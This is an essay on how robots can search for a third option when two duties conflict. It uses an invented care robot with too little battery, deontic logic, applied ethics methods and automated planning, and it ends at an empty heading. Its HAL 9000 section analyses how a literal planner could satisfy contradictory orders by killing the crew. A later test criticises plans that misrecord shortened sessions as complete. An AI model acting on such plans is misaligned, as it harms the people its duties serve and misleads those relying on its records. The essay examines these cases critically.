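# Creative conflict resolution for robots: searching for an action that satisfies two conflicting duties

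## Two duties and no known action that meets both

Creative conflict resolution is the search for an action that satisfies two duties that seem incompatible. It concerns robots and software agents that choose their own actions among people, such as care robots, delivery robots and assistants built on language models. A duty is anything such an agent must do or avoid, whether it comes from a promise, an instruction or a safety rule. Duties often conflict, and machine ethics, the field that studies how to build agents that respect them, has mostly asked which duty should take priority.

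That question assumes that the agent has already seen all its options, and it may not have. A third option, meaning any course of action outside the two the agent first considered, sometimes fulfils both duties. Hicks (2014), a philosopher, complained in the blog post *Virtue Ethics for Robots* that robot ethicists who start from principles generally treat the list of possible actions as fixed and known in advance. In *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents*, the roboticists Kasenberg, Sarathy and colleagues (2018) credited the post with the basic idea and developed it into a definition of situations that look like moral dilemmas to the agent but may have a way out that it has not found.

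### A care robot with too little battery

In an invented example, a care robot has 60 minutes of battery left and 120 minutes until its shift ends. During this shift, it must give Ana 50 minutes of walking practice and Ben 30 minutes of exercises. The shift is long enough for both sessions, with 40 minutes to spare, but they need 80 minutes of battery, which is 20 more than the robot has.

The robot's model of its world contains two plans, and either one would break a promise. If the robot serves Ana fully, it will have 10 minutes of battery left, which is too little for Ben's session. If it serves Ben fully, it will have 30 minutes left, 20 fewer than Ana needs.

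*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) describes an earlier, similar case, a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with a limited battery. The robot had norms, which are rules written so that a machine can check them: keep the rooms clean, avoid damage, let no human come to harm, and don't talk to people while they are speaking. Vacuuming used two units of battery per step, and waiting on the dock restored three. Recharging was therefore among that robot's possible actions from the start, whereas neither of the care robot's two plans involves a charger.

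### The conflict in symbols

Kasenberg and Scheutz write a conflict between two duties, using a formula they take from the logician Lou Goble, as

Oφ ∧ Oψ ∧ ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ)

Let φ (phi) stand for "Ana gets her 50 minutes" and ψ (psi) for "Ben gets his 30 minutes". O means "the agent has a duty to bring it about that", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ◇ means "it is possible that". Then Oφ ∧ Oψ ∧ ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ) means that the robot has a duty to give Ana her session and a duty to give Ben his, and that it is not possible for both to get their sessions.

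The formula doesn't require that the agent could do each thing separately, but the definition should. Goble's *Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas* and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* both include this condition. Suppose the robot had promised Ana 90 minutes on its 60-minute battery. Then φ would be impossible alone, so φ ∧ ψ would be impossible for any ψ, and under the formula Ana's session would conflict even with a duty not to bump into the furniture. The problem would be one promise the robot couldn't keep. In the actual case, 50 and 30 minutes each fit within the battery's 60, but their total of 80 does not.

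There is a well-known argument that nothing can ever satisfy the formula. It needs two principles, both of which many logicians accept:

1. "Ought" implies "can": if the agent has a duty to do something, it is able to do it (Oφ → ◇φ).
2. Agglomeration: if the agent has a duty to do φ and a duty to do ψ, it has a duty to do both (Oφ ∧ Oψ → O(φ ∧ ψ)).

Suppose the robot has a duty to serve Ana and a duty to serve Ben, but cannot serve both. By agglomeration, the two duties combine into a duty to serve both. Since "ought" implies "can", the robot is then able to serve both, which contradicts the supposition. So either duties never really conflict or one of the two principles is false.

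The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected agglomeration because a person in a conflict thinks she ought to do each thing but does not think she ought to do both. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, defends Williams's picture of conflict but thinks rejecting agglomeration entirely goes too far, because people combine their duties all the time when nothing prevents it. Beirlaen would drop agglomeration only when doing both is impossible. This seems to suit a robot that may have overlooked something, because if some plan serves both people, the restricted rule gives the robot a duty to serve both, whether or not it has found the plan.

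Kasenberg and Scheutz note that in standard logics of obligation, a single conflict makes everything obligatory. A machine that reasoned this way and had made two conflicting promises would therefore have a duty to do even unrelated, harmful things, such as flooding the kitchen. Kasenberg and Scheutz avoided this by having their agent find the weightiest set of norms that it could obey together.

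### What "possible" covers

Most of the difficulty lies in interpreting the diamond. Goble lets it stand for anything from logical consistency through physical possibility to what is practicable for this agent in this situation. The battery, not logic, prevents Ana and Ben from both getting their sessions. Williams thought that in all interesting moral conflicts, the facts rather than logic prevent the agent from meeting both duties. Beirlaen illustrates this with Mary, who has promised to meet one friend at the airport and another at a gym some distance away, both at 7pm. If the airport meeting were at 10pm, she could keep both promises.

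*The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) separates several readings of "can". A weak reading requires only that the outcome be possible somehow, while a stronger one requires that the agent be able to see to it. If a nurse could lead Ben's exercises, then it is possible for both patients to get what they need this afternoon, although the robot still cannot provide both sessions in its 60 minutes.

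An agent can have an ability without knowing how to use it. Logicians who study agency say that an agent has a causal ability when some choice open to it would bring the result about, and an epistemic ability when, roughly, it knows of an action that guarantees the result. Someone who doesn't know a safe's combination can still turn the dial to the right numbers, so they have the causal ability to open it but not the epistemic one. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) sets out both kinds, along with a disagreement over how to formalise the epistemic kind. One proposal, from the logician Jan Broersen, inserts a knowledge operator, so that having the ability means it is possible that the agent *knows* that it is seeing to φ.

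The care robot may be in the burglar's position. If there is a free charger around the corner, the robot has the causal ability to serve both Ana and Ben, but it lacks the epistemic ability because neither of its plans includes the charger. ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ) is true when checked against those two plans, but may be false when checked against everything the robot could physically do. "Conflict of duties" has to cover both duties that the agent cannot fulfil together and duties that it cannot fulfil together by any action it knows of.

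### Genuine dilemmas and quasi-dilemmas

A genuine dilemma is a conflict in which no available action fulfils both duties. Philosophers often use the term more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry reserves it for conflicts in which neither duty overrides the other. That excludes Plato's example of a man who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone out of his mind, because the man should obviously not return it yet. The wider sense is more useful here because ranking the duties doesn't settle much for an agent deciding whether to keep looking for an action that fulfils both. Even if Ana's session clearly matters more than Ben's, Ben loses his unless there is some way to serve them both.

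A quasi-dilemma is a conflict in which every action the agent knows of breaks some duty, while the agent does not know whether an unknown action would break none. Kasenberg and colleagues define it in two parts:

1. The agent is aware of several courses of action (doing nothing may be one of them), and each of these, or its outcome, violates some of the moral requirements that the agent knows it has.
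2. The agent is not immediately aware of a course of action that satisfies all of its requirements.

They add that the known actions must violate different requirements, to match the ordinary idea of a dilemma. This is true for the care robot, where one plan fails Ben and the other fails Ana. They use "not aware" to mean roughly that the agent cannot immediately retrieve the information that some particular plan would work. The agent might recognise a good plan if given one, but have too many plans to search through to find it.

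Their own example is a variant of the trolley problem. You are in the cab of a train with failed brakes, heading for five workers, and you have ten seconds to act. You can switch to a track with one person on it. In the textbook version, the only options are to switch or stay on course. But a real cab is full of buttons and levers, and one of them might be an emergency brake. The case is a quasi-dilemma because you don't know whether one is.

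A situation can be both a genuine dilemma, which depends on which actions exist, and a quasi-dilemma, which depends on what the agent knows about them. If the train has no working brake of any kind, the driver faces a genuine dilemma. Until she establishes that no brake works, she also faces a quasi-dilemma.

Philosophers have discussed a different kind of ignorance much more. In what the Stanford entry calls an epistemic conflict, the agent does not know which of two duties takes precedence. A robot in a quasi-dilemma could be certain that its promise to Ana comes before its promise to Ben, but it doesn't know whether it has to choose between them.

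Hicks had made the basic observation with a grimmer case. An automated weapons system meets an enemy squad barricaded in a building with a dozen children, and it must apparently either attack or let the squad escape. Hicks first calls this a moral dilemma, then points out that real cases offer more options. The system might use smoke to drive everyone outside, or call for support. Finding such moves takes what Hicks calls "tactical creativity", the use of particular features of the situation, which designers cannot do in advance. Hicks does not show that the smoke would work, and it might well hurt the children, but the argument depends only on there being more than two options. Hicks admitted knowing the robot ethics literature only slightly, but Kasenberg and colleagues, who knew it well, reported much the same gap. Existing architectures tended to work on problems that their designers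 had declared to be genuine dilemmas, or in simulated worlds small enough to check completely.

### Why the agent usually cannot tell

According to Kasenberg and colleagues, an agent has only two conclusive ways to learn whether a quasi-dilemma has a solution. It can find one, or it can go through all possible plans and show that each fails. The second usually takes far more work, because even a million failed plans don't rule out a solution if there are more to try, and there nearly always are. A robot that picks one of ten actions every minute for 120 minutes has 10¹²⁰ possible sequences, which is too many to check.

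Even a complete check would cover only the agent's plan space, meaning all the sequences of actions that its model of the world allows. If the care robot's model contains only two plans, the robot can check both immediately, but this only confirms that neither works. The robot cannot find a plan that uses a charger if the charger is missing from its model, however thoroughly it searches.

Kasenberg and colleagues give two reasons why an agent might miss a solution that exists. First, it has too many plans to consider. The care robot's designers may have written only two plans into the model, although the robot's basic movements combine into vastly more. Second, the agent has too little information about the world. It may not know that the charger in the corridor is free, or that Ben would be happy to wait until tomorrow. Both reasons can apply at once, as in another of their examples, where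 a military drone could stop a terrorist who is about to kill twelve people, but only by also hitting four civilians nearby. The drone cannot examine every possible flight path, and it cannot see into the terrorist's mind to know whether some lure would draw him away from the civilians.

The remedy depends on which kind of ignorance the agent has. If there are too many plans, it can search by thinking, which changes little or nothing around it. If it lacks information, it will probably have to act to get it, and acting can make things worse. The care robot can drive off to look for a charger, but driving uses battery, and it has only 10 minutes to spare if it is to give Ana her full 50. If it looks for 15 minutes and finds nothing, it can no longer carry out one of the two plans it started with. Asking Ben whether another time would suit him takes almost no time or battery. Kasenberg and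 colleagues make the same distinction in the train case, where shouting and waving at the workers is very unlikely to make anything worse. Whichever way the agent searches, it has to stop in time to act on the best plan it has.

### Joint solutions, compromises and reframings

Third options are not all equally good, and they come in three kinds.

A *joint solution* fully meets both duties. Suppose the robot learns of a charger that can add 20 minutes of battery in the 40 minutes that the sessions leave free. After serving Ben, the robot has 30 minutes of battery left. It charges to 50 and then serves Ana, so it keeps both promises in full.

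A *compromise* fulfils each duty in part. The robot walks with Ana for 40 minutes and exercises with Ben for 20, which uses up the battery. Ana gets four fifths of her session and Ben gets two thirds of his, so neither misses out entirely, but the robot has not strictly kept either promise.

A *reframing* changes the situation or the duties so that the original conflict no longer exists. For example, the robot asks Ben whether he can have his exercises tomorrow morning instead, and he agrees. The robot now owes only Ana a session today, and 60 minutes is plenty.

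The last two terms resemble two categories in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studies how people and language models handle dilemmas when they may go beyond the two given options. In that study, a compromise preserves at least one core aim from each side through a concrete decision rule. A reframed alternative introduces a new moral principle, brings in someone the original description left out, or redefines the time span or institutional setting. Moving Ben to tomorrow changes the time span, and fetching a nurse would bring in someone new. The study has no separate category for a plan that fulfils both duties in full. That category matters most for a robot, because it is the only one in which everyone gets what they were promised and nobody has to agree to anything.

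A joint solution can be hard to tell from a reframing, because recharging also changes the situation in a way. The difference is whether the duties change. If the robot recharges, it keeps both promises as it made them, whereas postponing replaces one promise with another.

Goble makes a related distinction between resolving a conflict and escaping from it. In his example, Ada has promised to take her son to the circus on Friday afternoon, and an important committee she serves on meets at the same time. If the meeting matters more, she can resolve the conflict by going to it, but she still ought to have taken her son to the circus. If she resigns from the committee, she escapes the conflict because she no longer has a duty to attend. Goble sets escapes aside because he is interested in the logic of a single moment, when the duties are fixed. A robot among people has more use for escapes,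 but it is less free than Ada to bring them about, because she can resign on her own authority while the care robot cannot decide for Ben that tomorrow is soon enough.

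## Why search before choosing, and what counts as success

If the care robot decided that Ana's session mattered more than Ben's, it could start walking with her immediately and leave Ben out. Searching for a third option takes time and perhaps battery power, and the robot may find nothing. It therefore needs a reason to search and a way to judge what it finds.

### The case for searching

Kasenberg and colleagues give the simplest argument. An agent that treats a solvable conflict as a dilemma is certain to break a duty, because it only chooses among plans that break one. In steps:

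1. Every plan the agent knows of breaks some duty.
2. If it chooses among those plans, it will break a duty, even if some other plan would break none.
3. If it searches first, it may find such a plan.
4. An agent should not break a duty that it could have kept at an acceptable cost.
5. So, if there is enough time, the agent should search before it chooses.

The first two steps follow from the definition of a quasi-dilemma. The doubtful parts are how likely the search is to succeed and what cost is acceptable. As a rough rule, searching is worthwhile when

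p × L > c

where p is the probability that the search finds a solution in time, L is how bad the broken duty would be, and c is the cost of looking. Suppose the robot measures everything in minutes of lost session, so that Ben stands to lose 30. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the building's map shows a free charger, looking at the map is worth 0.3 minutes, or 18 seconds, and it takes less time than that. Driving around to look for one costs battery, so it would need much better odds. A robot will rarely know p with any precision, but for a cheap search a very rough guess is enough.

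Philippa Foot's argument concerns what the agent can truthfully say afterwards. In *Moral Realism and Moral Dilemma* (1983), she wrote that an agent should "rack his brains for a way out" before declaring a conflict real. One way to fill in her reasoning is that "I couldn't keep both promises" is a good excuse only if the robot had grounds to believe it, and two failed plans are poor grounds if it never looked for a third. This gives the robot a reason to search even if there turns out to be nothing to find, because it can then give Ben an explanation it has checked.

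In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), Ruth Barcan Marcus held that we should arrange our lives and institutions so that conflicts of duty arise as rarely as possible. The robot could have avoided its conflict by checking, before it made the second promise, whether its battery would last the combined 50 and 30 minutes. Marcus also thought duties could conflict without the rules behind them being faulty. By her definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world where people can always obey all of them. The robot's two promises are consistent in this sense, since a robot with an 80-minute battery could keep both. But as the entry says, this kind of consistency doesn't help someone whose duties conflict in the actual world.

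Some philosophers distinguish conflicts that an agent creates through its own wrongdoing from other conflicts. Thomas Hill, whom the Stanford entry quotes, thought that people are morally required to act rightly from each new moment on, whatever they did before. If he is right, the robot has the same reason to search for an action that satisfies both duties whether the conflict arose from a careless promise or a battery fault.

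Foot and Marcus disagreed about whether genuine dilemmas can force people to do wrong. Marcus thought they could, and cited as evidence the guilt people feel whichever option they choose. Foot replied in *Moral Dilemmas Revisited* that feeling guilty doesn't show that one is guilty, and she denied that wrongdoing is ever inevitable. An agent has reason to search on either view. If some conflicts do force an agent to do wrong, it should check whether it is in one of them, and if none do, there is a permissible action that it has to find.

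However, on Foot's view the robot might act permissibly just by ranking the two promises and keeping the weightier one. W. D. Ross gives a reason to look further in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He thought that a duty keeps some of its force even when another duty outweighs it. In his example, a person who breaks a fairly trivial promise to help someone in need does nothing wrong, but she should still make it up to the person she let down. Similarly, Ben's claim still counts when the robot decides that Ana's is stronger, so the robot has a reason to prefer a plan that serves Ana and does something for Ben over one that serves only Ana.

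The logical principles that seem to rule out dilemmas, such as "ought" implies "can" and agglomeration, can also play a more modest role. According to the Stanford entry, some philosophers, including Holbo (2002), think these principles hold only in ideal worlds. On their view, the principles serve in the real world as rules of thumb, by which an agent in a conflict should look for a permissible option, though there may not be one.

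### How applied ethics made it a method

Philosophers who teach students, engineers and managers have turned this advice into techniques. In *A Practical Companion to Ethics*, Weston starts from a case that the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg used to study children's moral reasoning. Heinz's wife is dying of cancer, and a druggist wants $2,000, ten times what he paid, for a drug that might save her. Heinz can borrow only about half. The druggist refuses to lower the price or wait for the rest, so Heinz steals the drug. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should have stolen it.

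When Weston asks his classes what else Heinz could do, they suggest that he could offer to paint the druggist's house, tune the druggist's piano, or call a newspaper. He could also buy half the drug with the money he has and, if it works, ask for the rest as an advertisement for the cure. An adult workshop suggested that Heinz's wife commit the burglary herself, because the state has to provide medical care for prisoners. Another group wanted the whole town to steal the drug together.

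These answers show that people can quickly think of more than two options, but not that the options are good. Prison doctors probably wouldn't buy an untested drug at ten times its cost, and it is still theft if the whole town steals the drug. Weston accepts this because he wants people to produce ideas first and criticise them later. His techniques include brainstorming with a quota of ideas, asking strangers, and looking up a random word to see what it suggests. He once drew "oboe", which made him think of snake charmers, and then of Heinz going back to charm the druggist.

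The "intermediate impossible", a technique Weston takes from the writer Edward de Bono, would suit a machine quite well. It means imagining a perfect solution and working back to a practical one. For speeding, the perfect solution might be cars that can't exceed the limit. That is unrealistic, since drivers sometimes need to go fast in an emergency, but a car could sound a siren when it speeds. The care robot could start from a battery that never runs out, then notice that it only needs 20 more minutes and that a charger could supply them.

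Weston also recommends changing the situation that produces the problem, which is a more practical version of Marcus's advice. Some friends of his made a mess whenever they carried firewood through their house to the fireplace. They tried carrying it more carefully and then in a box, until a young cousin suggested cutting a small door in the wall beside the fireplace. In Heinz's case, this approach means asking why his wife has no insurance.

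Whitbeck, in *Teaching Ethics to Scientists and Engineers*, compares ethical problems with design problems. An engineer designing a bridge has to come up with designs herself rather than choose between two finished ones, and there may be several good designs as well as many that would fail. Whitbeck thinks ethics teachers too often set multiple-choice questions, such as whether an engineer should report a safety problem to the media and be fired, or keep quiet and keep her job. A more realistic question would be "you suspect that cold weather is affecting the gaskets on your vehicle, so what should you do?" Here the engineer isn't certain there is a problem, and nobody has told her what her options are.

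In *Ethics as Design*, Whitbeck (1998) credits the philosopher Stuart Hampshire with observing in 1949 that ethics courses taught students to criticise actions rather than to resolve problems. Hampshire said that a person with a problem needs a judge's skill in weighing options, but first has to come up with the options. Machine ethics has mostly built systems that weigh options rather than come up with them.

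Sometimes the agent resolves the conflict by checking a fact. Whitbeck (2011), in a later version of *Ethics as Design*, imagines a supervisor who orders an engineer to pour a regulated toxic substance down the drain. The engineer seems forced to either disobey or break the law, but she is assuming that the supervisor knows what the substance is. Whitbeck says she should verify that. If he doesn't know, he may withdraw the order once she tells him.

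In business ethics, Patricia Werhane calls the ability to find such options moral imagination. In her view, people see a situation through a conceptual scheme and have to notice the scheme before they can think outside it. The care robot's scheme might be the assumption that its battery is a fixed stock of 60 minutes to hand out. Rushworth Kidder recommends looking for a "trilemma" option, a third choice when there seem to be only two. *How Good People Make Tough Choices*, a University of Northern Iowa handout listing nine of Kidder's checkpoints, defines a trilemma option as one that "allows a win-win solution". *Methodologies for Case Studies in Engineering Ethics* (Harris, 2004) includes "finding a creative middle way" among the methods that rely on moral intuitions rather than a general theory.

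The seventh step in Kidder's checklist is to look for a third option (the "trilemma"), after the person has applied ethical principles to the original two. That order makes sense for someone who needs to understand the conflict before thinking about ways around it. For a robot that can check a map in a second, I would put the search before the principles.

### When no plan meets both duties in full

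Suppose there is no charger, Ben can't wait until tomorrow, and nobody else is free to help. Every plan now breaks a duty whether or not the robot searches, so the argument from a guaranteed violation no longer applies. Ross's argument still applies, because some plans leave Ana and Ben much better off than others. Kasenberg and colleagues accept that an agent may rightly follow a plan it finds that breaks some requirements, if the violations are less severe than those of the options it started with.

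Success therefore depends on how a plan compares with the alternatives, and there may be no single best plan. Whitbeck notes that two solutions to a design problem can have different advantages, with neither clearly better, while others are plainly wrong. The robot can reasonably stop at a plan that is clearly better than its first two plans, even if it can't prove it's the best available.

A compromise is an improvement only if partly fulfilling a duty is worth something. If the robot promised Ana 50 minutes and gives her 40, it could be said to have kept four fifths of its promise or to have broken it.

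The robot promised Ana 50 minutes of walking practice and gave her 40, so it has broken its promise and she can fairly complain. But she got most of the practice, and she could be annoyed about the missing 10 minutes and still much prefer 40 to none. The robot should therefore record both whether it did what it said and how much good it did. It needs the second record to judge whether a compromise is worth making, and the first to recognize that it still has something to put right afterwards.

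How much good it does to fulfill part of a duty depends on the duty. Let x be the share of the duty that the agent fulfills, and v(x) the share of the full benefit that results. For walking practice, the benefit might be roughly proportional, so that v(x) = x and 40 minutes gives Ana 80% of it. Other duties have a threshold, below which v(x) = 0. If you promise to drive a friend to the airport and drop her off halfway, she gets none of the benefit.

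Suppose Ben's exercises do nothing for him unless he completes all 30 minutes. If the robot gives Ana 40 minutes and Ben 20, Ana gets 10 minutes less than if the robot served her alone, and Ben gains nothing, even though the split looks fairer. The robot needs information about thresholds like this before it applies any rule for dividing its battery.

A money debt is the clearest example of a duty that can be partly fulfilled. Someone who owes $100 and pays $80 still owes $20, but the creditor can use the $80. Most prohibitions can't be partly fulfilled. A robot told to stay out of a bedroom hasn't obeyed if it goes only halfway in. Partly keeping a secret can be even harder, because someone who hears half of it may guess the rest. Some violations are still worse than others, so the agent has a reason to choose the mildest, but it shouldn't describe that as fulfilling part of the duty.

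For some duties, good results elsewhere also can't make up for a violation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Lisa Tessman's distinction between negotiable and non-negotiable requirements. Some other good can compensate for failing to meet a negotiable requirement, but violating a non-negotiable one imposes a loss that nobody should have to bear. Shortening an exercise session is surely negotiable, but leaving Ana on the floor after a fall in order to reach Ben on time is not. An agent that weighed both on one scale could end up leaving Ana there to avoid shortening a session.

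### Objections to searching

Van Amerongen (2004), in *The Moral Designer*, a review of Whitbeck's book on engineering ethics, objects that third options bypass the ethical question. In one of Whitbeck's cases, a town can afford to improve only one of two road intersections, a rural one with a few fatal accidents or an urban one with many minor accidents. Whitbeck suggests putting cheaper signs at both. Van Amerongen replies that this leaves open the hard question of how to weigh minor accidents against deaths.

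This is true, but the town's first job is to make its roads safer, and it may not need the answer to do that. Whitbeck points out that if drunk drivers cause most of the urban accidents, rebuilding the urban intersection would hardly help, so the town could spend the money on the rural one without weighing anything. Weston concedes that some situations really are dilemmas, and that a philosopher who wants to compare ethical theories can alter Heinz's case to close off the extra options. A thought experiment with fixed options is a fair way to study how people weigh duties, but it is a poor model of what to do when the options aren't fixed.

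Van Amerongen is still right that searching doesn't remove the need for weighing. Cheap signs at both intersections might prevent fewer deaths than a full rebuild of the rural one, so to choose the signs, the town has to decide how much the minor accidents matter. Only a joint solution lets the agent avoid that judgement, since every compromise requires deciding how much of one duty to give up for the other.

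A more practical worry is that searching delays help. Kasenberg and colleagues accept that using up the available time searching for a perfect plan may be worse than choosing the lesser evil. If Ana had fallen and needed immediate help, the robot shouldn't first spend ten minutes on Ben's timetable. But an agent can often search while it acts. The recharging plan works in either order, so the robot can begin Ana's session immediately and use the building's network to look for a charger while they walk. If it finds one, it recharges and then serves Ben. If it doesn't, it has still carried out one of its original plans without delay. This only works when the first step doesn't rule out the better plan, which the robot should check before it starts.

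Searching can also become an excuse for not choosing. If a robot looked for chargers until the shift ended, neither Ana nor Ben would get anything. The robot would still have decided against both of them, because doing nothing is also a course of action. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live and says that both will die if she refuses, so she can't avoid deciding their fate by refusing.

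The remedy is to make the robot keep a current best plan throughout the search and a set time for carrying it out. If asked, the robot should be able to say what it would do if it had to stop searching now. This makes it easier to tell a real search from a refusal, although people might still blame the robot for searching too long or too little. Kasenberg and colleagues called for experiments on how people assign such blame to humans and to machines.

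### Tests for a third option

Van Amerongen's most serious complaint is that Whitbeck gives no criterion of success. If the agent can choose which principles matter and how far to meet them, it is unclear how anyone could show that it chose badly. Whitbeck does require a solution to achieve its end, meet standards such as those of the agent's profession, respect background constraints such as human rights, and be reasonably secure against accidents. These requirements apply to ethical problems in general, but four tests are more useful for a conflict between two duties.

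**It serves the purpose of each duty as well as its wording.** The robot could stand in Ana's room for 50 minutes with its motors off, which would use little battery and let it record a session of the right length, but Ana would get no walking practice. To apply this test, the robot has to know what each duty is for, and it will often have to ask. If Ben mainly values the company, a visit from a volunteer might do more for him than exercises on a screen.

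**It wrongs no third party.** The corridor may have a charger that another resident needs for her wheelchair. If the robot unplugs the wheelchair to use the charger, it keeps both promises but leaves her stranded. A program that checks only the two conflicting duties would count this as a joint solution, so the robot has to check a plan against its other duties too.

**It is feasible.** The plan has to work with the time, battery and permissions that the robot has. The recharging plan barely meets this test, because the two sessions and the charging fill the whole shift. Even a short queue at the charger would cut into one of the sessions. Whitbeck's requirement that a solution be secure against accidents is a reason to prefer a plan with some slack, or at least to have a backup ready.

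An action doesn't count as a success if it only relabels the harm. The robot could give Ben 10 minutes and record it as a "short session", or treat his silence as a refusal. The conflict would disappear from its records, but Ben would still miss his exercises. A legitimate reframing changes either the facts or the duty, and the person with authority over the duty has to agree to any change in it.

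These tests rule options out but don't rank the ones that remain, so they address only part of van Amerongen's complaint. Compromises can also pass the first test to different degrees, which brings the agent back to weighing. But the tests still exclude many plans that an overly literal search would accept.

### HAL 9000

The best-known example of such a plan is fictional. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, kills four of the five astronauts. In the sequel, *2010*, HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, finds out why it broke down. HAL's basic purpose was to process information without distorting or concealing it, but officials had then ordered it to hide the real purpose of the mission from the two astronauts who were awake, and it could not do both.

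Chandra describes a malfunction rather than a clever plan. Still, it is easy to see how the crew's death would end the conflict, since HAL would have nobody left to deceive. The logic is simple. Let Cx mean "x is a member of the crew" and Tx mean "HAL tells x the purpose of the mission". In simplified form, the two duties are

∀x(Cx → Tx) and ∀x(Cx → ¬Tx)

The first means that HAL tells every crew member, and the second means that it tells none of them. They contradict each other if even one crew member is alive, but both are true if there is no crew, because HAL then has nobody to tell. Logicians call this vacuous truth. A program that searched only for a situation satisfying both formulas would therefore choose one with no living crew.

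HAL's plan to kill the crew is feasible, since HAL controls the ship, but it fails the other tests. It satisfies the wording of the duty to inform the crew while killing the people the duty was meant to serve. Having no one left to lie to is also not the same as being honest. The second test needs a slight correction, because the astronauts are not third parties. HAL owes them the truth, so they are part of the conflict. The test should ask whether the plan wrongs anyone at all, including them.

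An agent has to examine the steps of a plan as well as the final situation. If the officials had launched the ship without a crew, both formulas would also have been true and the ship would have ended up just as empty, but nobody would have died. That plan would have been a good example of Marcus's advice to prevent conflicts in advance.

HAL had better options. It could have told the astronauts that part of the mission was secret and that it had orders not to discuss it. That would have been a compromise, since HAL would still have concealed something, but HAL wouldn't have had to lie. It could also have asked mission control to lift the order.

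## How a planner searches for a third option

HAL could have asked mission control to lift its order, but a program can find that option only if its model includes asking as an action. Likewise, the care robot can find an option involving chargers only if its model includes the necessary actions. Whether either machine can find an action that satisfies both duties depends on how it plans.

### States, actions and goals

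In automated planning, a branch of AI, an agent works out a sequence of actions before taking any of them. *The MacGyver Test* (Sarathy and Scheutz, 2017) sets out the classical version, in which variables describe the situation. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which change the variables. The planner also gets a start state and a goal. A plan is any sequence of actions, and it solves the problem if it leads from the start state to a state where the goal holds.

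For the care robot, let b be the minutes of battery left and t the minutes of shift left. Let A mean "Ana has had her session" and B mean "Ben has had his". The robot starts with b = 60, t = 120, and A and B both false. Its goal is A ∧ B, and it has two actions:

- *Serve Ana.* Preconditions: A is false, b ≥ 50 and t ≥ 50. Effects: A becomes true, and b and t each fall by 50.
- *Serve Ben.* Preconditions: B is false, b ≥ 30 and t ≥ 30. Effects: B becomes true, and b and t each fall by 30.

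The simplest planner tries every action whose preconditions hold, then repeats this from each resulting state. If the robot serves Ana first, it has b = 10 and t = 70, so it can't serve Ben. If it serves Ben first, it has b = 30 and t = 90, so it can't serve Ana. The search ends after three states, including the start, and none of them satisfies the goal.

### Checking norms along the way

A planner that looks only at the final state ignores what the robot did to get there, which is how a dead crew could satisfy HAL's orders. Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, avoid this by writing an agent's values in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time. In this language, Fφ means that φ is true at some point and Gφ means that φ is true at every point. The care robot's norms might be

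FA, FB and G¬W

where W means "the robot is keeping another resident's wheelchair off its charger". If the robot unplugs the wheelchair for 20 minutes and then plugs it back in, the final state looks fine, but the plan violates G¬W.

Given a start state and a description of what each action does, a plan π produces exactly one sequence of states, and a program can check which norms are true of that sequence. Let Ω (omega) be the set of all the agent's norms and Sat(Ω, π) the set of those that π satisfies. The agent is looking for a plan for which

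Sat(Ω, π) = Ω

Grandi and colleagues define a moral conflict as a case where no plan of any length meets this condition. They use "moral" loosely, since an agent's values can include "do not leave doors open".

Grandi and colleagues' definition of a moral conflict depends on the agent's list of actions. They assume the agent knows its environment, so for them a moral conflict is a genuine dilemma. A robot with an incomplete model of its environment could prove that it faces a moral conflict in their sense and still be only in a quasi-dilemma.

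Some conflicts don't depend on the start state. Grandi and colleagues call a conflict physical if it would arise from any start state, given what the actions do, and logical if it would arise whatever the actions did. The care robot's conflict is neither, because it would disappear if the robot started with b = 80. But if T means "HAL tells the crew", then FT and G¬T conflict logically. A new action might resolve the care robot's conflict, but no action could satisfy both FT and G¬T, so an agent with those two orders should try to get one of them changed.

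Grandi and colleagues also prove that detecting a moral conflict is PSPACE-complete. Roughly, this means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but unlimited time. Every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Comparing two given plans takes only polynomial time, so it can be much easier to recognise a good plan than to find one.

Grandi and colleagues give the example of a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds a person blocking its way. It can ask the person to move, which delays the delivery, or sound a loud horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. The robot is meant to arrive, arrive without delay, avoid annoying anyone and avoid danger, but neither plan achieves all four. They resolve the conflict by ranking these values. The robot normally asks, uses the horn for an urgent delivery,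 and never uses it near the theatre. Every possible ranking selects one of these two plans or treats them as equal. A detour down another corridor might satisfy all four values, but the robot will never take one because its model doesn't include detours.

### Adding "recharge"

Suppose someone adds a third action to the care robot's model:

- *Recharge.* Precondition: t ≥ 1. Effects: b rises by 1 and t falls by 1.

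One minute of charging now gives one minute of work, so this charger is faster than the earlier one, which needed all 40 spare minutes to add 20. The same search now finds a plan:

| Step | Battery (b) | Shift left (t) | Sessions done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 120 | none |
| Serve Ben | 30 | 90 | Ben |
| Recharge 20 times | 50 | 70 | Ben |
| Serve Ana | 0 | 20 | Ben and Ana |

The plan also works with Ana first, although a tighter deadline could rule out one of the two orders. Charging for 20 minutes before either session would work only if the battery can hold 80.

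This plan has 22 steps, and with three actions there are 3²² sequences of that length, or about 31 billion. The planner doesn't have to try them all, because most violate a precondition and many of the others lead to the same states. The values of b and t depend only on how long the robot has charged and whom it has served. The robot can charge for 0 to 120 minutes, and there are four combinations of people served, so there are at most 121 × 4 = 484 states. A planner that records the states it has reached can check them all almost instantly.

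Finding the plan was therefore easy once the model contained the action. The robot's norms, battery and shift are the same as before. But the example leaves out the hardest step, coming up with the action, because "someone" added it to the model.

### Judging the plans, then changing the situation

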